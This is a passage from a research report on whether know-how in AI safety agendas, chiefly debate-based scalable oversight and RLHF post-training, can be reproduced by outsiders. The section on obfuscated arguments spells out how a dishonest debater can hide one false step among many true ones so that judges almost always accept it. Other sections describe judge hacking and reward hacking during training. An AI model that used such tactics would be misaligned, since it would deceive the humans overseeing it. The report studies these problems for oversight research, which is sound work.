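This formula rewards her for reporting what she really believes. If she is 90% sure, and rightly so, she can expect a score of −0.47 before the penalty. At 92% she can expect −0.40, so the gain from another round outweighs the penalty even if it makes her only two points more confident. The team thought this would be enough to keep judges going. But in about six of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round. The team suspected that judges were also put off by the effort of another round, which the formula left out.

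The experimenter also has to choose a baseline to compare debate with. The NYU team used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary preference labeling, where people rate a model's outputs. They developed this baseline only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cautions that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant is wrong so often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge hears an expert for each side but the experts do not respond to each other.

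In the final results, judges were 84% accurate in 154 debates and 74% accurate in 96 consultancies. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few sessions the true difference could be anywhere from just above zero to about 20 points. It was only barely significant after the team adjusted for differences between judges. The team estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable.

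### Finding and fixing flaws at OpenAI

The OpenAI team was mainly looking for rules under which a liar would almost always lose, and was less interested in an average benefit. Its target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Checking this was faster than running a statistical comparison, so the team could change the rules often. Its members did most of the testing themselves. They ran some debates, worked out how the dishonest side had won, wrote a rule to prevent it and started again.

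| How the dishonest debater won | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a word partway through | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays part of his score to choose the next claim |
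| Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right | The score depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, not just on who wins |

Cross-examination came out of debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement determines whether the tub overflows, but that displacement does not rise. Whenever his opponent attacked one meaning, the debater switched to the other. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment he made the claim, which does not know how the argument went afterwards. Since a person has no such copy, the team proposed questioning a teammate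 who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

These rules are now published with examples. The cross-examination rule led to a new theorem that extended the 2018 result to a larger class of problems. But the team found the flaws by watching debates fail, and a reader cannot learn from the published rules how to spot new ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

The next one came up while Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that the water had to travel equally far from each pipe, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake when she played the honest debater.

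Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. It contains a fatal error, and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is. They show with a logical example how to construct one. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither side can check, and she argues:

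1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Her opponent doesn't know which, so he challenges one at random. She defends that step by splitting it in the same way, with a new statement B. After ten rounds, the full argument would have 1,024 pieces, only one of them false. The opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having reached it, so the judge almost always sees a true statement.

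A judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano's partial examples of honest arguments each had about 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. If the judge trusts any argument in which nobody can show an error, she will accept obfuscated ones. If she rejects an argument whenever the other side insists there must be an error somewhere, honest debaters will lose too.

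An honest debater who has worked through many similar problems may sense, with good reason, that an argument takes the wrong approach. But she can't turn that intuition into a reason the judge can check. Obfuscation therefore works partly because some of her expertise is tacit.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. According to a reply beneath the post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Michael and colleagues later saw little sign of the problem in their own debates. This is weak evidence about physics debates, because their debaters could quote lines from a story and a physics debater often has nothing comparable to quote.

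In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving recalled that Barnes had quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until she got stuck on this one. He thinks the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, not only debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

The UK AI Security Institute describes obfuscation as a computational problem, because a dishonest debater can do little computation and force the honest debater to do far more. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed prover-estimator debate to address this. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

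The estimator never has to find the error. In the example above, he could say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, the second step is certainly wrong. To beat him, the prover would have to show which of his estimates was wrong, and she doesn't know either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that this depends on stability assumptions, which roughly mean that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument needs all of its 1,000 independent steps to hold. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to about 37%, and the prover can hardly show that any single estimate is wrong. An honest debater with a long, fragile argument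 may therefore still lose. An argument would be stable if it rested on many separate pieces of evidence and could survive the failure of several.

A mathematician could check the proof without meeting Brown-Cohen, but building the protocol takes other skills. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they call the first end-to-end test, with trained language models, and reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The fault could be in the protocol or in their version of it. A stranger working from the two papers would have trouble telling which, a problem Collins described as the experimenter's regress. Irving still said in 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

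### Why three studies of the same questions disagreed

After the OpenAI work, the best-known human experiments all used QuALITY. Alicia Parrish and colleagues at NYU published two studies in 2022, one with a single turn of debate and one with two, and neither found a significant benefit. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used models as the debaters and reported the highest accuracy.

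| Study | Who argued | What the judge could read of the story | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People, with at most one round of rebuttal | All of it, for 90 seconds | No significant gain from debate |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People, for as long as the judge wished | Only quotations | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models optimized to be persuasive | Only quotations | 88%, against 60% with no help |

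Khan's gap of 28 points and NYU's gap of ten are measured from different baselines, so the two studies probably agree better than these figures suggest. Khan's 60% baseline is the accuracy of people who answered with neither the story nor a debate, while NYU's 74% is the accuracy of people who had questioned an expert. In 91% of the NYU debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so unaided judges would have been right about half the time. Compared with that, debate raised their accuracy by about 34 points.

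Michael and colleagues suggest three explanations for why their results conflict with Parrish's. Parrish's judges could skim the story, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. Lying was also less risky for debaters who expected at most one rebuttal, and the judges could not ask questions. Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered. Questions from the judge are probably not essential, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped even when judges only read a finished debate with three turns per side. Access to the story seems the most likely explanation, since judges who can look for the answer themselves have less need of a debate.

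The skill of the debaters matters too. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found that debate gave no benefit over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating itself. In debates, 35% of what it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. They admitted they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions. Khan's team generated many candidate arguments and kept the persuasive ones, and judges did well with them. Someone who had read only the paper by Michael and colleagues might have concluded that models of that period could not debate usefully.

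These groups knew each other. Two of Parrish's co-authors, Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, were on the later NYU team. That team thanked Khan, Irving and Barnes for comments on its draft, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* acknowledges Michael, Khan and Irving. One group could easily pass on what it had learned by trial and error to the next without publishing it.

### A larger human study

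Carro and colleagues, most of them in Argentina, include none of the NYU study's authors. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and each person judged one session. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, so the experimenters did not need to hide a text. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

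Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and if those are the real counts, the final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The team also says the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but it reports a p-value of 1.0 for that change, so the data don't support the claim.

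This is the closest there is to independent confirmation that debate can help human judges, but it is not a reproduction of the NYU result, since nearly every part of the design was different.

### Debates between models, with models as judges

Many recent experiments use no human participants. The experimenter writes prompts for two strong models and a weaker judge model, and can then run thousands of debates. The earliest attempts to train models to debate were discouraging, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a first success.

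Results since then depend heavily on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. They also had to be careful about scoring, since a lone consultant can make a judge more inclined to agree. If 80% of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts every answer is 80% accurate but has caught no errors. The paper therefore reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers and would be about 44% for this judge.

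Training adds the problem of judge hacking, in which debaters learn to please the judge without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a single model to satisfy a model judge on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge's scores kept rising, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, researchers looked for a less resource-intensive test to run before training. They generated several arguments at a time and kept the one the judge rated highest. Where this led to judge hacking, adding more rounds of debate helped.

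Irving is less satisfied with such experiments. He told 80,000 Hours that when models try to reason back and forth, the debate "just gets a few steps and then falls apart", whereas people can argue for hours and cover dozens or hundreds of points. A few extra rounds could still be useful. The human debates at NYU averaged only 2.7 rounds, which was enough for a question about a short story. Irving is concerned about harder questions, where a superhuman debater could sustain a much longer argument than today's models can, and where obfuscation is more likely.

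### Does a model judge preserve the craft?

Using a model as the judge does let outsiders copy part of the craft. They can download the prompts and run them without screening crowd workers, holding feedback sessions or worrying about how long each debater takes to write. At least one outsider has rerun a small version of a published debate experiment from its public code.

But a model judge may already know the answer. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before reading any debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The human judges started at 41.3%. Debate serves a different purpose for a judge who is usually right already, so neither model's result is much evidence of how debate would affect people judging questions they know little about.

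Some experiments need a model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, studies whether a weaker model can give a stronger one better training rewards. But Michael and colleagues expected people to supply the judgments that train an AI judge, and to keep checking it as the debaters improved. In mathematics, researchers can catch judge hacking because they know the answers. For questions without known answers, they would need people who can judge well, and somebody who knows how to find and train them. If human studies stopped, experiments between models could continue for years without anyone knowing whether the results applied to human oversight.

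Companies might not preserve the human side either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though several companies research them.

### The five measures for debate

Running a debate from published rules is a different skill from designing rules and noticing how debaters get around them, so the table lists them separately. The NYU pilots offer a small sample for the third measure. Michael and colleagues gave reasons for all five of their main design choices, so the share with no stated rule is zero. But one of the five, the penalty for extra rounds, did not work as they expected. The true share is probably higher, since they listed only the choices they remembered making.

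The availability of materials varies by project. The NYU team and Carro's team both released their code and data. Readers of *Debate update* have reported links that no longer open, and one asked for the set of questions and arguments to be published. The NYU experiments with AI debaters used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody can repeat them exactly without that version.

**Agenda:** debate and scalable oversight. **Date:** October 2026.

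| Measure | Running a published protocol | Designing protocols and finding their flaws | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | One small rerun with models. No exact repeat of a human study and no count of failures | No clean test. The main human studies before 2026 had people or advisers in common | Low |
| People who hold the skill | Unknown, but able students can learn to debate and judge | Unknown. The same few names recur from 2018 onward | Low |
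| Decisions with no stated rule | Probably few where the appendices are full | None of five in the NYU pilots, or one of five after testing. No trial on outsiders | Low |
| Supervised time | No reliable figure. Most NYU debaters arrived with at least a year of competitive debating | No reliable figure. One study took an experienced team nearly a year | Low |
| Working materials | Code and data are public for two human studies, but nobody has reported a recent test | The OpenAI rules are readable, but some linked examples are not | Medium |

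## Know-how in reward modeling and post-training inside AI companies

Every company that sells a chatbot relies on post-training. Outsiders have had to work out much of the method from what those companies publish.

### From preferences to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2020 to train models to summarize Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated that work and wrote down what they had to get right. They first trained a language model on 116,722 human-written summaries so that it could produce passable ones.

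The next step is to collect preferences. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, then pick the better one. Somebody has to write their instructions, which settle questions such as whether a dull but accurate summary beats a lively one with a small mistake. Somebody also has to decide which raters and comparisons to drop.

The reward model learns from these choices. It gives each summary a score, and training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

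loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the score of the summary the rater preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. Suppose the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores wouldn't change the probability or the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

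Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to earn high scores. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much:

reward = score − 0.05 × KL

KL divergence measures how far the model's choice of words has drifted from where it started. Someone has to choose how heavily to penalize this drift and when to stop training.

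Finally, the engineers have to find out whether the summaries really improved. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare each summary with a human-written one, and it chose their best large model's summary nearly 80% of the time. Longer summaries won more often, so the team also compared summaries of similar length and found that the training still helped.

Two of the four runs with the smallest model went wrong. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, but even after penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points, their total rewards were higher than those of the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. When the team read some samples, they found sentences with all the spaces removed. An engineer who went by the reward alone would have kept those two runs and discarded the better ones. In this case, the GPT-3.5 comparisons revealed that there was a problem, and reading samples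 only showed what it was. But a model used as a judge can miss the same flaws as the reward model, and then someone has to find them by reading samples.

### What the raters' labels meant

OpenAI released the preference data, but with few notes on how it collected them. The smallest reward model agreed with the raters 77% of the time in one batch of comparisons but only 51% of the time, about chance, in another. An outsider can't tell whether the raters, the instructions or the summaries changed between batches.

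The comparisons used for testing also have a confidence label between 1 and 9. Huang and colleagues took low numbers to mean low confidence, and they could not explain why the reward models did so well on them. These are the figures for their largest reward model:

| Confidence label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

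Agreement falls toward the middle of the scale and then rises again, and there is no label 5. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, so a rater who chose 1 was as confident as one who chose 9. The raters' instructions would have settled this quickly. This knowledge was easy to put into words, but it was missing from where these researchers looked.

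### Repeating OpenAI's work

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an earlier project by Shengyi Huang, who led the summarization project. He and two colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code for training models to write in a chosen style. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing. The old code ran only on a machine with eight graphics processors of one particular type, and they could rent such a machine only from Amazon.

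They eventually matched OpenAI's training curves very closely. One obstacle was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Two popular software libraries implement it slightly differently, so with the same settings, one makes larger changes early in training. A larger model sometimes drifted much further from its starting point with one version than with the other, but tests on a small model alone would have missed this because it did about as well with either.

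The 2023 team left out summarization because they found the training "time-consuming and brittle". One run took almost four days and would have cost roughly $3,000 on rented hardware. Five months later, the 2024 team succeeded with newer hardware and different models. They reproduced the pattern that larger models write better summaries, and their two larger models beat the one OpenAI had released. They didn't try to match OpenAI's exact scores.

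They numbered 25 details. The table shows five of them, with the Adam problem from 2023 added:

| Detail | What happens if an engineer misses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use different markers for the end of a text and for blank filler | The model never learns to stop and rambles on | Reasoning |
| Switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network | The same text gets a different probability each time, so the penalty is unreliable | Reasoning |
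| Read the score only at the end-of-text marker | The engineer uses scores that mean nothing and are almost always negative | Observation |
| Give −1 to any summary that has no end marker | The summary has no defined score, and the model has less reason to be brief | Reasoning |
| Use the same version of Adam as OpenAI | Early in training, KL is about 6 times as large, and PPO has to limit changes 4.4 times as often | Measurement |
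| Rescale the rewards in each batch (optional) | Summaries are longer and win more often, but not when compared at equal length | Measurement |

Some of the 25 entries describe the data or the software, and others report findings about the reward model, so not all 25 are hidden traps. Huang and colleagues compared results with and without only one detail, the rescaling of rewards, and it turned out to be optional. So nobody knows how many of the 25 a newcomer could get wrong and still succeed.

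The team had to guess some of the details. They inferred the rule about end markers after noticing that summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens. OpenAI's paper also left out a square root in the formula for the reward model's starting weights, although the public code had the correct formula. For a model that represents each token with 2,048 numbers, the printed formula makes the spread of the weights about 45 times too small.

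Neither team mentions help from OpenAI, so both probably reproduced the work with little or no contact with the company. But Huang already had experience with PPO, having published a list of 37 details of the algorithm in 2022. His success shows that an experienced engineer can recover the procedure from code and data, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the paper.

### Open recipes since 2024

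The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has since published complete recipes for general-purpose assistants. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built *Tülu 3* from base models that Meta had released. They published their data, code and tests, the model after each stage of training, and a discussion of methods that did not reliably help. They noted that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data.

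The recipe has three stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then learns from preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Finally, it trains on tasks such as mathematics problems and receives a reward only when a program confirms the answer is correct.

The results were close to those of some company models of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.2 on the team's tests, compared with 75.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 69.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The largest version averaged 80.7, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4o. The gaps were wider on safety, where the 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.5 points below Claude 3.5 Haiku and the largest version scored 4.2 points below GPT-4o. For every other skill, the team set aside some tests that it did not look at during development. It had none for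 safety, so the safety scores could be too generous.

A recipe that works for one base model may need adjusting for the next. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's own OLMo 2 model needed much higher learning rates (how much the weights change at each step) than the Tülu 3 recipe had used. Someone who copied the old rate would have trained a worse model without seeing any error message.

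In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released everything from the original training text to the finished models. They compared their main model only with other downloadable models, so their results don't show how far it was from companies' best private models. It scored slightly higher than Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, on one set of mathematics problems, but about ten points lower on a test of graduate-level science.

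The Olmo team turned some judgments into procedures. To choose a mixture of training data, they added each source to a small base mixture and measured the effect. Adding examples of precise instructions raised an instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Someone still has to decide whether to accept that trade-off. The team also picked final versions partly by asking them a series of "vibe-test" questions. A successor who had the questions could ask them again but might not recognize a worrying answer.

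These recipes contain little about managing human raters. For each preference pair in one version of Olmo 3, the team took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a very small Qwen model, and nobody compared the two. They also trained on reasoning written by models from Qwen and DeepSeek. This is cheap, and it lets outsiders learn some of a company's know-how from its models' answers. But they would not learn how to write instructions for raters or notice when the raters have misunderstood them.

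Other researchers have started to use the releases. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 Olmo 3 models through different training stages to find where answers lose their variety. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how Olmo 3 models make risky choices after each stage, and finds no systematic effect from either of the last two stages. Nobody could run these studies on a model released only in its finished form.

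### Character training and what companies disclose

Companies also train their models to have certain character traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness, and publish a good deal about the traits they want. In 2023 Anthropic released a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to choose between answers, and in 2024 it published an article on the character of its model Claude. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Both companies issue system cards, which mostly report how finished models performed in tests.

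An outsider can read a company's constitution and system card to learn what it was aiming for and see some evidence of whether it succeeded. These documents generally omit the training examples, their proportions, the instructions to raters and the failed runs. Even people who had the code and data for the summarization work had to guess at some steps, and someone with only a constitution and system card would have to guess at nearly all of them.

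In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first open version of character training. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters ranging from loving to sarcastic to malicious. A larger model answered questions while following a constitution, and a smaller model answered the same questions without it. The team then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on those too.

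The characters were fairly stable. In one test, the team put an answer from the original model into a conversation and asked the retrained model to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95 (1 is perfect) for the three models tested, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 when the team left out the reflections and conversations.

The results call for caution, partly because all three models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters. The team also used the teacher model as the judge in several tests, and acknowledges that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, one model's score fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with both of the benevolent characters measured, although the team concluded that only the malicious character noticeably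 reduced general ability.

Maiya and colleagues could not compare their method with Anthropic's, so how close the two are is also unknown. One of them, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, so the project had some contact with the company. The open teams also share members, so their successes are not independent evidence that people without such connections could do the same. Huang worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and Nathan Lambert worked on those two and on the character training.

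### Secrecy, scale and tacit knowledge

One way to understand why outsiders fall short is to ask what they still could not do if they had a company's files, and then its computers as well.

Companies could end the secrecy by publishing their files, including the raters' instructions, the data mixtures and the logs of failed runs, but this might help competitors, and some of the data may be private. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that a company will preserve its own knowledge. OpenAI's 2019 data became partly unusable within about four years.

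More computing power would solve the problem of scale. Ettinger and colleagues say that post-training has less developed theory than earlier stages, so they have to run many experiments to find good settings. For the first stage of post-training alone, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, this cost about $74,000. They later extended a single reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 processors, which cost about $226,000, and stopped for lack of computing power while the model was still improving. An outsider with the same skill and knowledge but without that money would get a worse model.

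The remaining know-how is closer to tacit knowledge. It includes sensing when a rising reward doesn't reflect real improvement, choosing between two versions of a model with similar scores, and knowing which odd samples are worth an afternoon of investigation. Working beside an experienced engineer is probably the best way to learn this, though a collection of samples with her comments might teach part of it.

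These causes overlap. Some failures appear only in large models, so only people with access to those models learn to recognize them. Companies also forbid these people from describing much of what they saw. An outsider may therefore not know which remedy to ask for.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote afterwards that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

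OpenAI kept training models, so post-training did not become dormant there. The company still had its code, its data and engineers who ran preference training for its products every day. Those engineers could presumably have trained a reward model as well in June as in April.

The team instead studied how to supervise a model when raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. In its best-known experiment, it imitated this by training a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. Engineers doing commercial work get plenty of practice in getting models to produce answers that raters like, but much less in noticing when raters like a wrong answer. So a company could lose most of its judgment about this problem while its products kept improving.

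Some of that judgment moved elsewhere when Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead work on similar questions. But researchers who leave a company can't take its files with them, and those who stay with the files may not know why an old experiment used a certain setting or why the team gave up on a promising result.

No public evidence shows how much know-how OpenAI lost. The company could find out by asking current staff who were never on the team to rerun one of the team's unpublished experiments from the internal records.

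### The five measures for post-training

The table separates running the procedure from judging whether a model behaves as intended, because running the procedure is much easier to learn from public materials.

**Agenda:** reward modeling and post-training. **Date:** October 2026.

| Measure | Running the procedure | Judging and shaping behavior | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | Huang and colleagues succeeded with public code and data, though two of four small runs failed. No count of other attempts | No clean test. The open character training had an Anthropic co-author and no company results to compare with | Medium for the procedure, low for judgment |
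| People who hold the skill | Unknown, but probably many across companies and open projects | Unknown, and mostly inside companies. The open teams have members in common | Low |
| Decisions with no stated rule | Probably few for small models, since experiments can settle most settings | No measured share. The Olmo 3 team chose final versions partly by impression | Low |
| Supervised time | No reliable figure. Huang had at least two years of published work on PPO before he succeeded with summarization | No reliable figure | Low |
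| Working materials | Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are public. OpenAI's 2019 code needed rare hardware by 2023, and part of its data was unusable | Constitutions and specifications are readable. Companies' rater instructions and training logs are mostly private | Medium |

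## Which research skills training programs manage to teach

The scoring sheets for all four agendas have almost no figures for supervised time. Training programs are a good source of these figures because they take in newcomers on a known date, teach them for a known period and then ask what they learned. Their results also help show whether someone restarting an agenda could train new researchers from what the previous ones wrote down.

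### Fast and slow feedback

Nanda's point that slow feedback makes taste slow to learn also applies to other research skills, which he sorts by how long feedback takes. A learner knows within minutes or hours whether her code runs and what a single experiment showed. Feedback takes days for understanding a concept or exploring a problem, weeks for choosing experiments and deciding when to drop a project, and months for coming up with good ideas. Nanda advises people to practice the skills with fast feedback first and to borrow what they lack from others, for example by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project.

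A short task can require a skill that takes a long time to learn. Reading a chart may take a minute, but learning to notice when it doesn't support the conclusion takes much longer.

This division suggests what a program of a given length could teach. Suppose that feedback on the four kinds of skill takes one hour, two days, two weeks and four months of full-time work. A learner would then get this many rounds of practice:

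| Skill | Feedback takes | Rounds in 5 weeks | Rounds in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiments | 1 hour | 200 | 480 |
| Understanding concepts, exploring a problem | 2 days | 12 | 30 |
| Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to stop | 2 weeks | 2 | 6 |
| Having good research ideas | 4 months | 0 | 0 |

The intervals are illustrative, but any reasonable intervals give a similar pattern. A five-week course should be able to teach people to run standard experiments, but it will probably do very little to improve their choice of problems. A 12-week program should teach somewhat more about making decisions within a project. If its participants stayed for another year, they could see about three ideas through to a result.

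### ARENA, a set curriculum

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches mainly through programming exercises. Its eighth course ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. Participants spent a week each on neural network basics (optional), interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can or will do. In the last week they did a small project. They worked in pairs and could call a teaching assistant when they got stuck. Of 571 applicants, 27 started the course and 26 finished it.

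Participants rated their own skills before and after the course, from 1 for a complete beginner to 10 for a complete expert. ARENA had asked the 29 participants in its January course to do the same. These are the averages:

| Skill | January course | May–June course |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability in general | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Finding a circuit, the part of a network that does a particular job | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
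| Reinforcement learning in general | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Building an agent with PPO | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Evaluations in general | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

After both courses, participants were more confident about each specific task than about the field it belongs to. This is what we would expect if the feedback argument is right, since learners can quickly see from the exercises whether their circuit or agent works. But it could also be because a whole field always contains more to learn than one task.

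The May participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks on the course. If they were right, the course saved them less than six weeks, and most of what ARENA teaches is already codified. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Another doubted she would have learned even a tenth of the material by herself.

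Participants thought they could have learned the material from the week on evaluations alone in 1.3 weeks, the lowest figure for any topic. But they also complained that the exercises gave less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks, and some wanted to be told what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one. They had apparently learned the software easily but noticed that they hadn't learned how to judge an evaluation's quality.

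All of these figures are self-ratings. ARENA used a coding test to choose participants but relied on surveys to measure their progress, and it had no control group. Its participants were also unusually able. In the May course, 12 of the 26 held a doctorate or were working toward one, and eight had already done some work in AI safety. The six who had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end had all confirmed them before the course began. Two others said that being there had led directly to a hiring process.

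A better comparison would not cost much. Eight people ARENA selected for the May course couldn't attend. ARENA could send people in that position the same exercises, then give them and the attendees a practical test five weeks later. The groups would be tiny at first, but after a few courses they might be large enough to show whether the teaching makes much difference.

### MATS, research with a mentor

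MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has each newcomer do research under an experienced mentor. In summer 2026 the main program lasted 12 weeks, and MATS says about 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows therefore have far more time than ARENA participants to see how a project turns out.

MATS says it tries to develop scholars' depth (technical ability and expertise in one area), breadth (familiarity with the rest of the field) and research taste. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 scholars chosen from 429 applicants. On ten-point scales, the average scholar reported improving by 1.93 points in breadth, 1.53 in depth and 1.35 in taste.

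The order fits Nanda's division, but the gap between depth and taste is much smaller than it implies. Perhaps mentors do pass on taste within a few months. It is at least as likely that scholars overrated their own taste, given Nanda's warning about early confidence. (The gains look smaller than ARENA's, but the two programs asked different questions of people with different starting points.)

Mentors also evaluated 56 of the scholars. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% could found a new research organization. Founding an organization presumably takes more judgment about what to work on than writing a paper, but it also takes money and managerial ability. These figures are predictions, and nobody compared the scholars with similar people who had no mentor. Such people exist, since 24%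 of the scholars said that without MATS they might have spent the winter doing independent alignment research with no mentor.

### What mentors' ratings measure

The most detailed figures on the program come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's applications and ratings, published outside its own website. In the cohorts it covers, mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. They did not rate research taste separately, although research execution probably includes some of it.

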